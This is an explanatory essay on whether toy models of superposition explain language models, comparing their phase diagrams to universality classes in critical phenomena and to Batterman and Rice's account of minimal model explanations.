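# Do toy models of superposition explain language models as minimal models? Universality classes and their critics

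## Features, superposition and universality classes: the background

Toy models of superposition are very small neural networks that store more pieces of information, called features, than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Toy Models of Superposition* to study this kind of storage, which they suspected also happens in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A toy network that stores five features in two dimensions has fifteen adjustable numbers, while a large language model has billions or more. Can such a small network explain anything about a large language model, and if so, what makes the explanation work?

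According to *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, the usual defence of simplified models in science is that they correctly represent the causes that make a difference and distort only what does not matter much. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) instead emphasise showing that the details separating a model from its targets are irrelevant, so that the model and its targets belong to one universality class. That term comes from the physics of fluids and magnets, and work on toy networks has its own vocabulary.

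### Features that share a space

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of m numbers, the activations, which define a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Most work in this area assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space. Each feature that is present contributes an arrow along its direction, longer if the feature is stronger, and these arrows add together.

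The best-known sign that networks work this way is arithmetic on word vectors. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues think the evidence for the assumption is good, but they do not treat the assumption as trivial. They consider three definitions of a feature without committing to one, though they lean towards counting any property for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron.

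A neuron here is one of the m coordinates in a layer where the network's design makes the coordinate axes special. Researchers often cannot interpret a network neuron by neuron, because not every feature lies along one axis. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in a vision network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

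One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is possible because a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

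In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, as an example of superposition. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes them, so the active feature is recovered exactly. If two features are active at strength 1, the readout is 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation vector is zero. An empty input would also give zero, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

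So the arrangement works well as long as features seldom occur together. If each of the three is active independently on 1% of inputs, about 3% of inputs contain exactly one feature and are reproduced perfectly. About three inputs in ten thousand contain two, and one in a million contains all three. The literature calls rarely active features sparse, and there is reason to think many features of language are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example, since language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names must make up far less than a millionth of the training text.

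Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. But the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and there are no more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues accordingly define superposition by the feature directions, and they also require that a single decoder can recover every feature to within some tolerance. Without that requirement, the definition would include sets of directions that interfere too much for the features to be recovered.

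### The toy model

The network of Elhage and colleagues takes a list x of n feature values, squeezes it into a hidden vector h with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(W^T h + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction in which the network represents feature i. The network reads the features back out with the transpose, W^T, then adds a bias b, a list of n numbers, before applying the ReLU. A slightly negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. If the network does not represent a feature at all, the bias can supply that feature's average value as a guess.

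The data are synthetic. Each x_i is non-zero with activation probability p, and when it is non-zero it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a squared error in which every feature has a weight I_i, its importance:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network twenty features and five hidden dimensions, and made each feature 30% less important than the one before. A version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were nearly always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU version began to store additional ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important. They drew what they call a phase diagram, which shows how the outcome depends on sparsity and importance.

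A language model differs from the toy model in almost every respect. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that came next. It has many layers and uses attention, a mechanism that carries information from one position in the text to another. The toy model has one narrow layer and no attention, its input is not a sequence, and its only task is to copy that input.

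Perhaps the largest difference is that the experimenter supplies the toy model's features in advance, while a language model forms its own from text. In the basic set-up, the toy model's features are also independent of one another, whereas many properties in text occur together. Elhage and colleagues think that correlations of this kind are essential to understanding superposition in the real world. Researchers can also read the toy model's feature directions directly from the columns of W. For a language model, as Shi and colleagues point out, they first have to assume that features are directions and then estimate which ones.

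Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure about the geometric arrangements and the course of training. They wrote that their best validation was the agreement between the toy model's predictions and earlier observations of polysemantic neurons. This support is weaker than it sounds, because a rotation alone also produces polysemantic neurons. Physics offers a more demanding standard. In one case, a model that omits nearly everything about its target still predicts a number correctly, and physicists can show why.

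### The same exponent in water and in magnets

As the temperature and pressure of boiling water rise together in a closed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the steam denser, until the difference between them disappears at 647 kelvin. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide has one at 304 kelvin. Similarly, a magnet's magnetization shrinks as the magnet warms and vanishes at a critical temperature.

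Physicists describe such a change by an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and non-zero on the other. As the physicist Leo Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains, each transition has its own. For a fluid it is the difference in density between liquid and vapour; for a magnet, the magnetization. Just below the critical temperature T_c it follows a power law:

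order parameter = B (T_c − T)^β

The power β is a critical exponent. If β is 1/3, getting eight times closer to the critical temperature halves the order parameter. If β were 1/2, the same step would cut it to about 35% of its earlier value. The coefficient B and the temperature T_c differ from one substance to the next, but the exponent is the same for all simple fluids and some magnets, a sameness physicists call universality.

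Measurements of the critical exponent β in fluids agree substantially, but not perfectly, with theory. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim fitted data on seven fluids with an exponent of 1/3, as Kadanoff recounts in *Theories of Matter* (2010). *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* collects later measurements on fluids, including values of 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.002. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise theoretical figures, and its results for two related exponents imply that β is about 0.326. The measured value of 0.341 differs from this by more than its stated uncertainty, and the experiments are less accurate than the theory.

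The standard theory before the 1970s, which the Soviet physicist Lev Landau published in 1937, also gave every system of this kind the same exponent, but its value of 1/2 was wrong. Landau's theory assumes that only fluctuations on the scale of atoms matter. *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (Wilson, 1982) describes how drops of water and bubbles of steam mix at the critical point at every size from the atomic to the visible, and turn the fluid milky by scattering light. A theory has to account for fluctuations of all those sizes.

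The Ising model gives the correct exponent. It is a grid of "spins" that can each point only up or down, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. This is a crude model of a magnet and an even cruder one of water, since it contains no moving molecules. Yet the three-dimensional Ising model, the liquid-vapour transition and magnets whose spins line up along a single axis all have the same β, and together they form a universality class.

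The renormalization group, for which Kenneth Wilson won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1982, is a procedure for finding which details of a system still matter as we view it from further and further away. For example, we can divide an Ising grid of 81 spins into nine blocks of nine and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of its spins do. We then rescale the grid so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were, and work out how strongly they must influence one another for the large-scale behaviour to stay the same. As we repeat these steps, some quantities, such as the distance from the critical temperature, grow. Others shrink, and one that drops to a third of its strength each round is down to 1/81 after four rounds. Two materials tuned to their critical points can begin with different forces between their particles and still reach the same fixed point, a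 set of strengths that further rounds leave unchanged. Systems that reach the same fixed point make up a universality class, and they share β because it depends only on how the strengths change close to that point.

Few details survive the procedure, mainly the number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of the order parameter. Physicists call such details relevant, meaning that changing one moves a system into another class. For example, the Ising exponent is 1/8 in two dimensions, so a thin magnetic film and a solid block belong to different classes. Switching from one simple fluid to another changes the critical temperature but not the class, so the molecular differences between them are irrelevant in this sense.

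Two systems can have similar critical exponents without belonging to the same universality class. The philosopher Robert Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, reproduces a table with older values of β, 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for superfluid helium, and on that basis groups the helium with the fluids. *Theories of Matter* takes the standard view that superfluids belong to a different class, because their order parameter has two components and that of an ordinary fluid has one. The values of β are so close that separating the two groups requires an argument about symmetry.

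Interpretability researchers also use the word "universality", but in a different sense. In *Zoom in*, Olah and colleagues (2020) use it for the claim that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. That claim could be true even if the networks shared no exponent and no one had shown that their details stop mattering.

### What is to be explained

The thing to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum, is easy to confuse with whatever explains it. Batterman illustrates the point with rainbows. We can ask why the rainbow now in the sky has bows with a certain spacing, and the answer may have to mention the sizes and shapes of the drops in this shower. We can also ask why the spacing is the same in shower after shower although the drops differ. Batterman thinks that answering the first question, even for every rainbow there has been, would arguably not answer the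 second.

The critical point raises the same two kinds of question: why water has an exponent of about 0.326, and why carbon dioxide and certain magnets share it. A physicist can calculate the number from the Ising model, but the calculation alone gives no reason to expect the same number in water. One also needs the renormalization group, which shows that the differences between water and a grid of spins fade away.

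The term "universality class" has a loose sense and a strict one. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences, and Kadanoff observes that people now use the phrase for almost any deep and unexpected likeness. In this loose sense, saying that two systems share a class only restates the similarity to be explained. In Batterman's strict sense, it means that the systems flow to the same fixed point, which explains something but is much harder to establish. Anyone making the strict claim about neural networks needs a counterpart to the block-by-block averaging used for spins.

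One also has to decide which fact about language models to explain. If a particular neuron responds to two unrelated things, the explanation presumably lies in that network's weights and training data. Other facts are patterns across networks, such as networks of different designs, trained on different text, all representing more features than they have dimensions, if they do. Another pattern is that the loss of language models falls as a power law in their size, over several orders of magnitude. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tries to explain this pattern with the model of Elhage and colleagues, after changing how it samples the data. The quantity to compare between the toy model and language models is again an exponent.

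## How sparsity and importance decide whether features overlap

When a toy network has more features than dimensions, training can have three outcomes for each feature. The network can leave the feature out, so that its column of W shrinks to nearly zero. It can give the feature its own dimension, at right angles to every other feature. Or it can store the feature in superposition, along a direction that overlaps with those of other features. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their networks seemed to switch sharply from one outcome to another, and drew phase diagrams to find where the switches happen.

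*Toy Models of Superposition* uses two numbers to tell whether a feature is left out, has a dimension to itself, or overlaps with other features. The first is the length of the feature's direction, ‖W_i‖, which is about 1 if the feature is represented and about 0 if it is left out. The second measures how far the other features project onto that direction, and it is zero if the feature has a dimension to itself.

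### Why overlap can pay

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. For that linear version, Elhage and colleagues adapt an older result and write the loss as roughly

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Suppose two features, with importances 1 and r, must share one dimension. If the network leaves out the feature with importance r, the loss is r. If it stores the two in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], the first sum falls to zero but the second rises to 1 + r, so the loss is always higher.

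The ReLU removes negative interference, so two features stored in opposite directions cause errors only on inputs where both are active. Elhage and colleagues show this by splitting the loss by the number of features active at once. When features are sparse enough, most inputs have at most one active feature, and on those inputs storing features in opposite directions adds no loss.

### Two features in one dimension

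The simplest phase diagram has two features and a single hidden dimension. The importance of feature 1 is fixed at 1, while that of feature 2 runs from 0.1 to 10 along one axis. The activation probability of both features runs from 1 down to 0.01 along the other. At each point, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured the point by what happened to feature 2.

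Next to this, "Toy Models of Superposition" presents a calculated diagram, which it calls a "toy model of the toy model". The diagram shows which of three candidate solutions has the lowest loss. The candidates are W = [1, 0], which leaves out feature 2; W = [0, 1], which leaves out feature 1; and the antipodal solution W = [1, −1], which stores both features in opposite directions.

The following calculation is this report's own and can be done by hand. Let the features be independent, each active with probability p and, when active, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let feature 2 have importance r, which is at most 1.

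If the network leaves out feature 2, it reproduces feature 1 exactly, and its best guess for feature 2 is the average value, p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of feature 2, which is p/3 − p²/4. So

loss when feature 2 is left out = r (p/3 − p²/4)

If the network stores both with zero bias, the hidden number is x_1 − x_2 and the two readouts are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). Inputs with one active feature come back perfectly. If the values are 0.7 and 0.2, the readouts are 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6 on average, and both features are active with probability p². So

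loss when both are stored = p² (1 + r)/6

Storing both gives the lower loss when

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

The threshold is about 0.57 if the features are equally important, 0.16 if feature 2 is a tenth as important, and 0.02 if it is a hundredth as important. Some values of the loss show how quickly the balance shifts:

| p | r = 1, feature 2 left out | r = 1, both stored | r = 0.1, feature 2 left out | r = 0.1, both stored |
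|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.011 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

Sparsity favours overlap because leaving a feature out adds a loss roughly proportional to p, while overlap adds a loss proportional to p². So however unimportant feature 2 is, storing it reduces the total loss when p is small enough. Importance matters because overlap also causes errors in the readout of feature 1, and those errors count in full however small r is.

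If feature 2 is more important, the roles reverse and the threshold becomes 4/(5 + 2r). When p is above 4/7, feature 2 is absent if r is below 1 and is the only feature represented if r is above 1. When p is below 4/7, superposition occupies a wedge between those two regions, and the wedge widens as the features become sparser. At p = 0.16, it stretches from r = 0.1 to r = 10.

This compares only the three candidates. A trained network can also learn other lengths, other biases, or two directions that agree in sign. Even so, Elhage and colleagues found the same three regions in their trained networks, although their diagram is blurry around the point where the regions meet. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* repeated the two-feature experiment in 2025, and its ordinary toy network also leaves out the last feature when sparsity is low.

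An exact calculation moves the boundary only slightly, from p ≈ 0.57 to p ≈ 0.58. In *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, Gerraty (2023) worked out the full loss for two equally important features in a network without biases, letting the weights take any value. By his formula, the best antipodal weights at the boundary are about 1.06 and −1.06, slightly larger in magnitude than in the candidate solution.

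On the dense side of the boundary, the best solution without a bias is to point both features the same way, with weights of about 0.71 each, so that the network returns the average of the two values for both features. Tom McGrath of DeepMind had already described this solution in a comment published with the original paper, calling it the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised it was possible without correlated features. When the features are equally important, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from leaving one feature out and using the best bias. The calculated boundary is therefore about right, but a dense network need not choose one feature over the other.

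### Jumps and gradual changes

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, and say they do not mean the technical sense in physics, where a discontinuity arises only in the limit of an infinitely large system. The change in their calculated diagram is what physicists call first-order, because the loss curves of two solutions cross and the lowest achievable loss has a kink where one solution replaces the other. In the calculation above, with r = 1, the slope of the lowest loss against p drops from 0.38 to 0.05 at p = 4/7.

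A calculation that picks the best of three fixed solutions can only produce jumps, so finding them this way would not be surprising.

The better test is to let the weights vary freely, as McGrath did. He found that even in the smallest toy model, some changes are gradual. As sparsity changes, the best weights shift smoothly from one arrangement towards another, which explains the blurry patch in the trained diagram. But the change from antipodal to "confused" features appears to be a jump, and Gerraty confirms this for equal importance.

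A related model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* helps explain why both kinds of change occur. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it takes up, and examine how much the loss falls when that capacity increases slightly. When the loss is at its minimum, a little extra capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature keeps a whole dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount even when the feature already has a full dimension, and it gets no capacity if the reduction would be smaller even when it has none.

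When features are dense, each extra unit of capacity is worth more than the last, so the best solution gives a feature full capacity or none, and a small change in importance can flip it between the two. When features are sparse, returns diminish, so sharing capacity is best, and a feature passes gradually from absent to shared to fully represented as its importance rises.

Scherlis and colleagues could find an exact solution to their model because it squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and computes a single weighted sum instead of rebuilding the whole list. Sharing becomes possible when the kurtosis of the features, a measure of how heavy-tailed their values are, exceeds 3. For values spread evenly around zero, that means p below 0.6. This is close to 0.57, but the models and the values differ enough that the match may be a coincidence.

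The resulting diagram resembles that of a physical system in which a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point, beyond which change is continuous. But Scherlis and colleagues think it is unclear whether anything in the diagram corresponds to critical exponents, the quantities that water and magnets share. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used another toy model in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. As features became more frequent, the model's solutions shifted smoothly from mostly monosemantic to mostly polysemantic, with no sharp transition.

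### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues study three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of the third, "extra" feature and comparing four candidate solutions. The network can leave out the extra feature, leave out one of the others, put the extra feature in an antipodal pair with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. They again report sharp boundaries in both the calculated and the trained diagrams.

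The losses from the two-feature calculation still apply. If the extra feature has importance r and the others have importance 1, pairing it with one of them gives a loss of p²(1 + r)/6, and pairing the other two gives a loss of p²/3. The extra feature should therefore be paired only if r is below 1 and p is below the same threshold as before, 4r/(2 + 5r). Once r exceeds 1, it gets its own dimension at every level of sparsity. In the two-feature case, by contrast, a feature ten times as important as its partner still had to share a dimension when p was below 0.16.

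Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, the triangle, in which all three features overlap and their directions are 120 degrees apart. The omission doesn't matter at equal importance and high sparsity, because the triangle's loss is about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 of one pair and one separate feature.

The contrast between the two cases helps to explain a result from Scherlis and colleagues, who trained the model of Elhage and colleagues with six features. In three dimensions, a feature stayed in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but in five dimensions it did not. Five dimensions can hold six features with only one pair sharing a dimension, and that pair can be two unimportant features. In three dimensions all six have to pair up, so giving one feature its own dimension means dropping another or packing the rest more tightly.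 If dropping one is the only alternative, then by the calculation above the important feature stays in its pair until its importance reaches about 2/p, or roughly 200 when p is 0.01.

Whether a feature overlaps with others therefore depends on its own sparsity and importance, the number of features per dimension, and the activation function. When Redwood Research, which also produced the paper by Scherlis and colleagues, repeated the original experiments, its phase diagrams looked quite different from one activation function to another.

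### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Superposition takes several forms. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. At p = 0.2 it stored four features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. At p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each active feature produces a positive signal of about 0.31 in the readouts of its two neighbours. The network reduces these signals with a negative bias.

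To study larger arrangements, they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and defined the dimensionality of a feature as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. This is the same quantity that Scherlis and colleagues call capacity. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. As the features became sparser, the scores did not slide evenly downwards. They clustered at particular fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a shape called the square antiprism. Pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

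Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. The two problems are similar because, if a fixed number of equally important features have directions of length 1 and only one is active at a time, minimising the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible.

Small changes in the data bend these shapes, and larger ones break them. Starting from a regular pentagon at p = 0.05, Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, and the other four directions moved towards it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution snapped to two antipodal pairs without it. The loss curves of the two shapes cross there, so this is a first-order change as well. Training often stopped at the worse of the two shapes, and they had to train each network several times and keep the best.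 (Correlated features rearrange the shapes too.)

Some of these results require the number of features to be small, because only then can one list and compare the candidate solutions. The polytopes also appear in networks with 30 dimensions, but these networks split into small orthogonal blocks, each with a few features in one, two or three dimensions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, associate such shapes with few active features and few dimensions, and they find a different, continuous transition in large systems.

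The way features overlap appears to change even at moderate size. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained networks with 160 equally important features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.01. Every feature had a direction of substantial length. Each overlapped slightly with very many others instead of strongly with one or a few, so the features were still in superposition but did not form tidy pairs and pentagons.

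Bal also found that insufficient training can look like superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, no features need to overlap, but after 1,500 training steps at p = 0.01 his measure classified 82% of them as in superposition. After 8,000 steps, it classified none that way. The network learns rare features slowly because they appear in few training examples. His counts of features with their own dimension are less useful, since at p = 1 they include all 160 features in a space with room for only 20.

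### What the diagrams say about real networks

Elhage and colleagues claim that superposition happens in some neural networks, since it happens in their toy models, which are neural networks. Beyond that, they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They found some of the geometry "too elegant to be true" and think there is a good chance it is partly specific to the toy model. Shi and colleagues add another reason for caution, which is that the model of Scherlis and colleagues tends to form one large block of overlapping features, while the ReLU model forms several small polytopes, even though the two models differ mainly in their task and activation function.

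The effect of sparsity has some support outside the toy model. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest this happens because later layers represent more specific things, such as a floppy ear rather than an edge, and specific things are rarer. Their explanation fits the phase diagram, but they did not measure how rare the features were, and layers also differ in other ways.

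They argue that if superposition ends at a sharp boundary, or phase change, every model may have a regime in which superposition disappears completely. Researchers might be able to push a model into that regime, probably with a large loss in performance. This argument depends on real networks having such a boundary. Some other toy models show smooth transitions, which weakens the argument, though superposition can also fall to zero gradually.

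Nobody can yet use p and r to place a language model on these diagrams. Each of the model's features has its own sparsity and importance, and Elhage and colleagues list estimating how these two properties vary across features among their open questions. They consider this variation the most important thing to know about a model if one takes the toy models seriously.

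## Batterman and Rice: a model explains when the details are shown not to matter

If models explain by resembling their targets, the toy superposition model is a poor candidate for explaining language models. Batterman and Rice argue that some models explain without much resemblance, and that most philosophers are wrong about what makes these models explanatory. They use one example from fluid flow and one from evolutionary biology.

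### Explaining by common features

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, writing about neuroscience, require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to the parts, activities and properties of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. The mathematical relations between the variables must also correspond to causal relations between the parts. Kaplan and Craver call this requirement model-to-mechanism mapping.

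Michael Strevens holds that a model explains a phenomenon by correctly including the factors that make a difference to whether it occurs. The model can be false about everything else, and its falsehoods are useful because they indicate what makes no difference. For instance, a textbook derivation of Boyle's law treats gas molecules as if they never collided, which Strevens interprets as a way of saying that collisions do not matter to the law. Michael Weisberg's similar idea of "minimalist idealization" means building models that contain only the factors that make a difference, such as the Ising model.

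Christopher Pincock holds that a mathematical model represents a system when its structure maps onto the system's structure, an account that does not depend on causes. A graph of the bridges of Königsberg, for example, has the same pattern of connections as the bridges, and one can prove from it that no walk crosses each bridge exactly once.

Batterman and Rice call all of these common-features accounts. The accounts differ on whether the important features are mechanisms, difference-making causes or mathematical structures, but in each, a model explains because it shares those features with its target.

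Batterman and Rice argue that such accounts confuse how accurate a model has to be with what makes it explanatory. They accept that a model has to get something right, but deny that it explains by doing so. They think the explanation comes from showing why the many things the model gets wrong make no difference to the behaviour in question.

The two views differ when someone has listed similarities between a model and its target but hasn't shown that the differences are harmless. A common-features account can count the model as explanatory if the listed features are the right ones, but for Batterman and Rice the main part of the explanation is still missing. When the differences have been shown to be harmless, the disagreement can look like a dispute about words, since anyone who shows that everything except three features is irrelevant has also found three common features.

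### A fluid made of hopping particles

Their first example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid that Goldenfeld and Kadanoff compare to a square dance in *Simple Lessons from Complexity* (1999). The particles sit on a grid where every point has six neighbours, and each particle carries an arrow pointing towards one of them. At each time step, every particle moves to the next point along its arrow. Then, wherever the arrows at a point cancel out, they all turn by 60 degrees.

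Suppose one particle arrives at a point heading east and another heading west. Their momenta add up to zero, so both turn and leave in opposite directions along a different line of the grid. There are still two particles and their total momentum is still zero, so the rule conserves both quantities, as collisions between real molecules do. Hardly anything else about the rule is realistic, since real molecules move at many speeds and in more than six directions.

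Individual particles move erratically, but averaged over large patches and many steps, they flow like a liquid. In a channel with two walls that slow the particles, the average speed follows a parabola, with zero speed at the walls and the greatest speed in the middle. Real fluids that flow smoothly through a channel have the same profile, which follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. The match holds when the flow is much slower than sound and the channel is much wider than the spacing of the grid.

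Goldenfeld and Kadanoff derive the equations of fluid flow from locality, conservation and symmetry, and the hopping particles obey all three. Particles influence only those close by, quantities such as momentum are conserved, and a fluid has no preferred direction.

The symmetry is the hardest to reproduce, because every grid has preferred directions. Whether they affect the large-scale flow depends on a sum over the allowed directions of motion. We take each direction's component along a chosen line, raise it to the fourth power and add up the results. The sum is 2.25 for every line on the six-way grid. On a square grid it is 2 along the axes and 1 along the diagonals, so a fluid would flow differently depending on its direction. The shape of the grid is therefore a relevant detail, although neither grid resembles water.

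According to Batterman and Rice, saying only that the model explains the flow of water because both have locality, conservation and symmetry leaves out most of what needs explaining.

### Three questions about a shared pattern

They ask why these common features are necessary for the pattern of flow, and why the remaining details, which the model omits or misrepresents, are irrelevant to it. They also ask why very different fluids share these features.

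Listing the common features answers none of these questions. Batterman and Rice start with the question about irrelevant details and expect the answers to the other two to follow from it. The method is to consider a large space of possible systems, including water, oil, the hopping particles and fluids that nobody has ever made, and to show that the differences between some of them fade as the scale grows. Near a critical point, the renormalization group does this by averaging over blocks. The systems whose differences fade make up a universality class, and Batterman and Rice use "delimiting the class" to mean finding out which systems belong to it.

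Once someone has delimited the class, the necessary features are the ones that cannot change without taking a system out of it. All members have these features because a system without them would not be in the class and would not show the pattern. The common features are therefore a by-product of the argument, whereas a common-features account starts with them. A physicist is justified in studying the hopping particles in place of water because both belong to the class.

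The answer about why different fluids share the features is the least satisfying of the three. It explains why every fluid that flows in this way conserves momentum, but not why water or oil conserves momentum in the first place. Critics have raised related objections. Marc Lange, in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), argues that the account risks collapsing into the common-features view it opposes.

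A derivation from one realistic starting point does not answer the question about irrelevant details. In *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle*, the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld (2023) describes taking his students through a long derivation of the Navier–Stokes equations from the theory of colliding gas molecules, then a short argument based on general considerations. Most of them find the long derivation more convincing. But it is valid only at very low density, and the equations also describe dense fluids extremely well, so the details of a thin gas cannot be the reason why water obeys them.

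### One son for every daughter

Batterman and Rice's second example is the geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females, even though they live very differently and determine sex in different ways. This explanation does not use the renormalization group.

Every animal in these species has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have exactly as many offspring as the females. Suppose there are 40 males, 60 females and 120 offspring. The average male has three offspring and the average female two. A parent who has only sons can therefore expect 50% more grandchildren than one who has the same number of daughters, so an inherited tendency to have sons will spread. As it spreads, males become more common and the advantage shrinks, until it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If males outnumber females, a tendency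 to have daughters will spread for the same reason.

Selection balances the total resources parents put into each sex. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, a parent can raise two daughters in place of one son. Selection then stops favouring either sex when the average son has twice as many offspring as the average daughter, which happens when there are two females for every male. The one-to-one ratio is the special case in which sons and daughters take equal resources to raise.

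The standard version of the model assumes an infinite population that mates at random. It leaves out the chromosomes or temperatures that determine sex, and the history of how any actual population reached its ratio. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains the pattern because these details do not affect the ratio that selection leads to, as long as parents can exchange sons for daughters at a fixed rate. Populations with such a rate, which biologists call a linear substitution cost, form the universality class.

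Random mating is an irrelevant detail for species in which many families mix, but it matters for certain parasitic wasps whose young mate where they hatch. William Hamilton showed in 1967 how such mating affects the sex ratio. Brothers compete with one another for mates, so extra sons bring their mother few extra grandchildren. If n mothers lay their eggs in each place, his basic model predicts that a fraction (n − 1)/2n of the offspring will be male. This is a quarter with two mothers and approaches a half as the number of mothers grows.

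The term "universality class" is looser here than in the physics of critical points, because no procedure of repeated averaging carries different species to a common fixed point. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena* (2017), which applies the account to a model of financial crashes, finds that both cases have a class of models that are alike in some important way and an explanation of why all the systems in question belong to it. In Fisher's case, the explanation is an argument about where selection reaches equilibrium. A class of neural networks would also need an explanation of this kind, but it could come from an argument other than the renormalization group.

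### Turning one system into another

Batterman later described what needs explaining more exactly, as a kind of stability in which the large-scale pattern stays the same when small-scale details change. Following Kadanoff, he imagines a parameter λ that gradually turns one system into another. In an Ising magnet, λ can be the strength of the interaction between next-nearest neighbours divided by the strength of the interaction between nearest neighbours. At λ = 0 only nearest neighbours interact, and at λ = 1 both interactions are equally strong.

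Let m₀(h, ε) be the magnetization at λ = 0, where h is the strength of an outside magnetic field and ε measures the distance from the critical temperature. Universality implies that for other values of λ the magnetization is

M = a m₀(bh, cε)

The numbers a, b and c depend on λ, but the function m₀ does not. Changing λ stretches the axes of the graph without changing the shape of the curve. With no outside field, m₀ is proportional to ε^β just below the critical temperature, so M is proportional to a c^β ε^β, and changing λ changes the coefficient a c^β but not the exponent β.

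Batterman defines a universality class as a set of systems that such changes can turn into one another without affecting the scaling behaviour. Other changes, such as letting the spins of an Ising magnet point in any direction in space, do affect it and move the system to a different class. An explanation therefore has to show why the scaling behaviour stays the same under the first kind of change and why it depends on symmetry and the number of dimensions.

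He supports this with a remark by the physicist Michael Fisher (not the Fisher of the sex ratio). Suppose a huge computer solved the equations of quantum mechanics for real materials, and the exponents turned out to depend only on dimension and symmetry. Fisher thought we would still not understand why. The computer would have shown that the pattern exists and correctly predicted each instance of it, without showing what makes the other details irrelevant.

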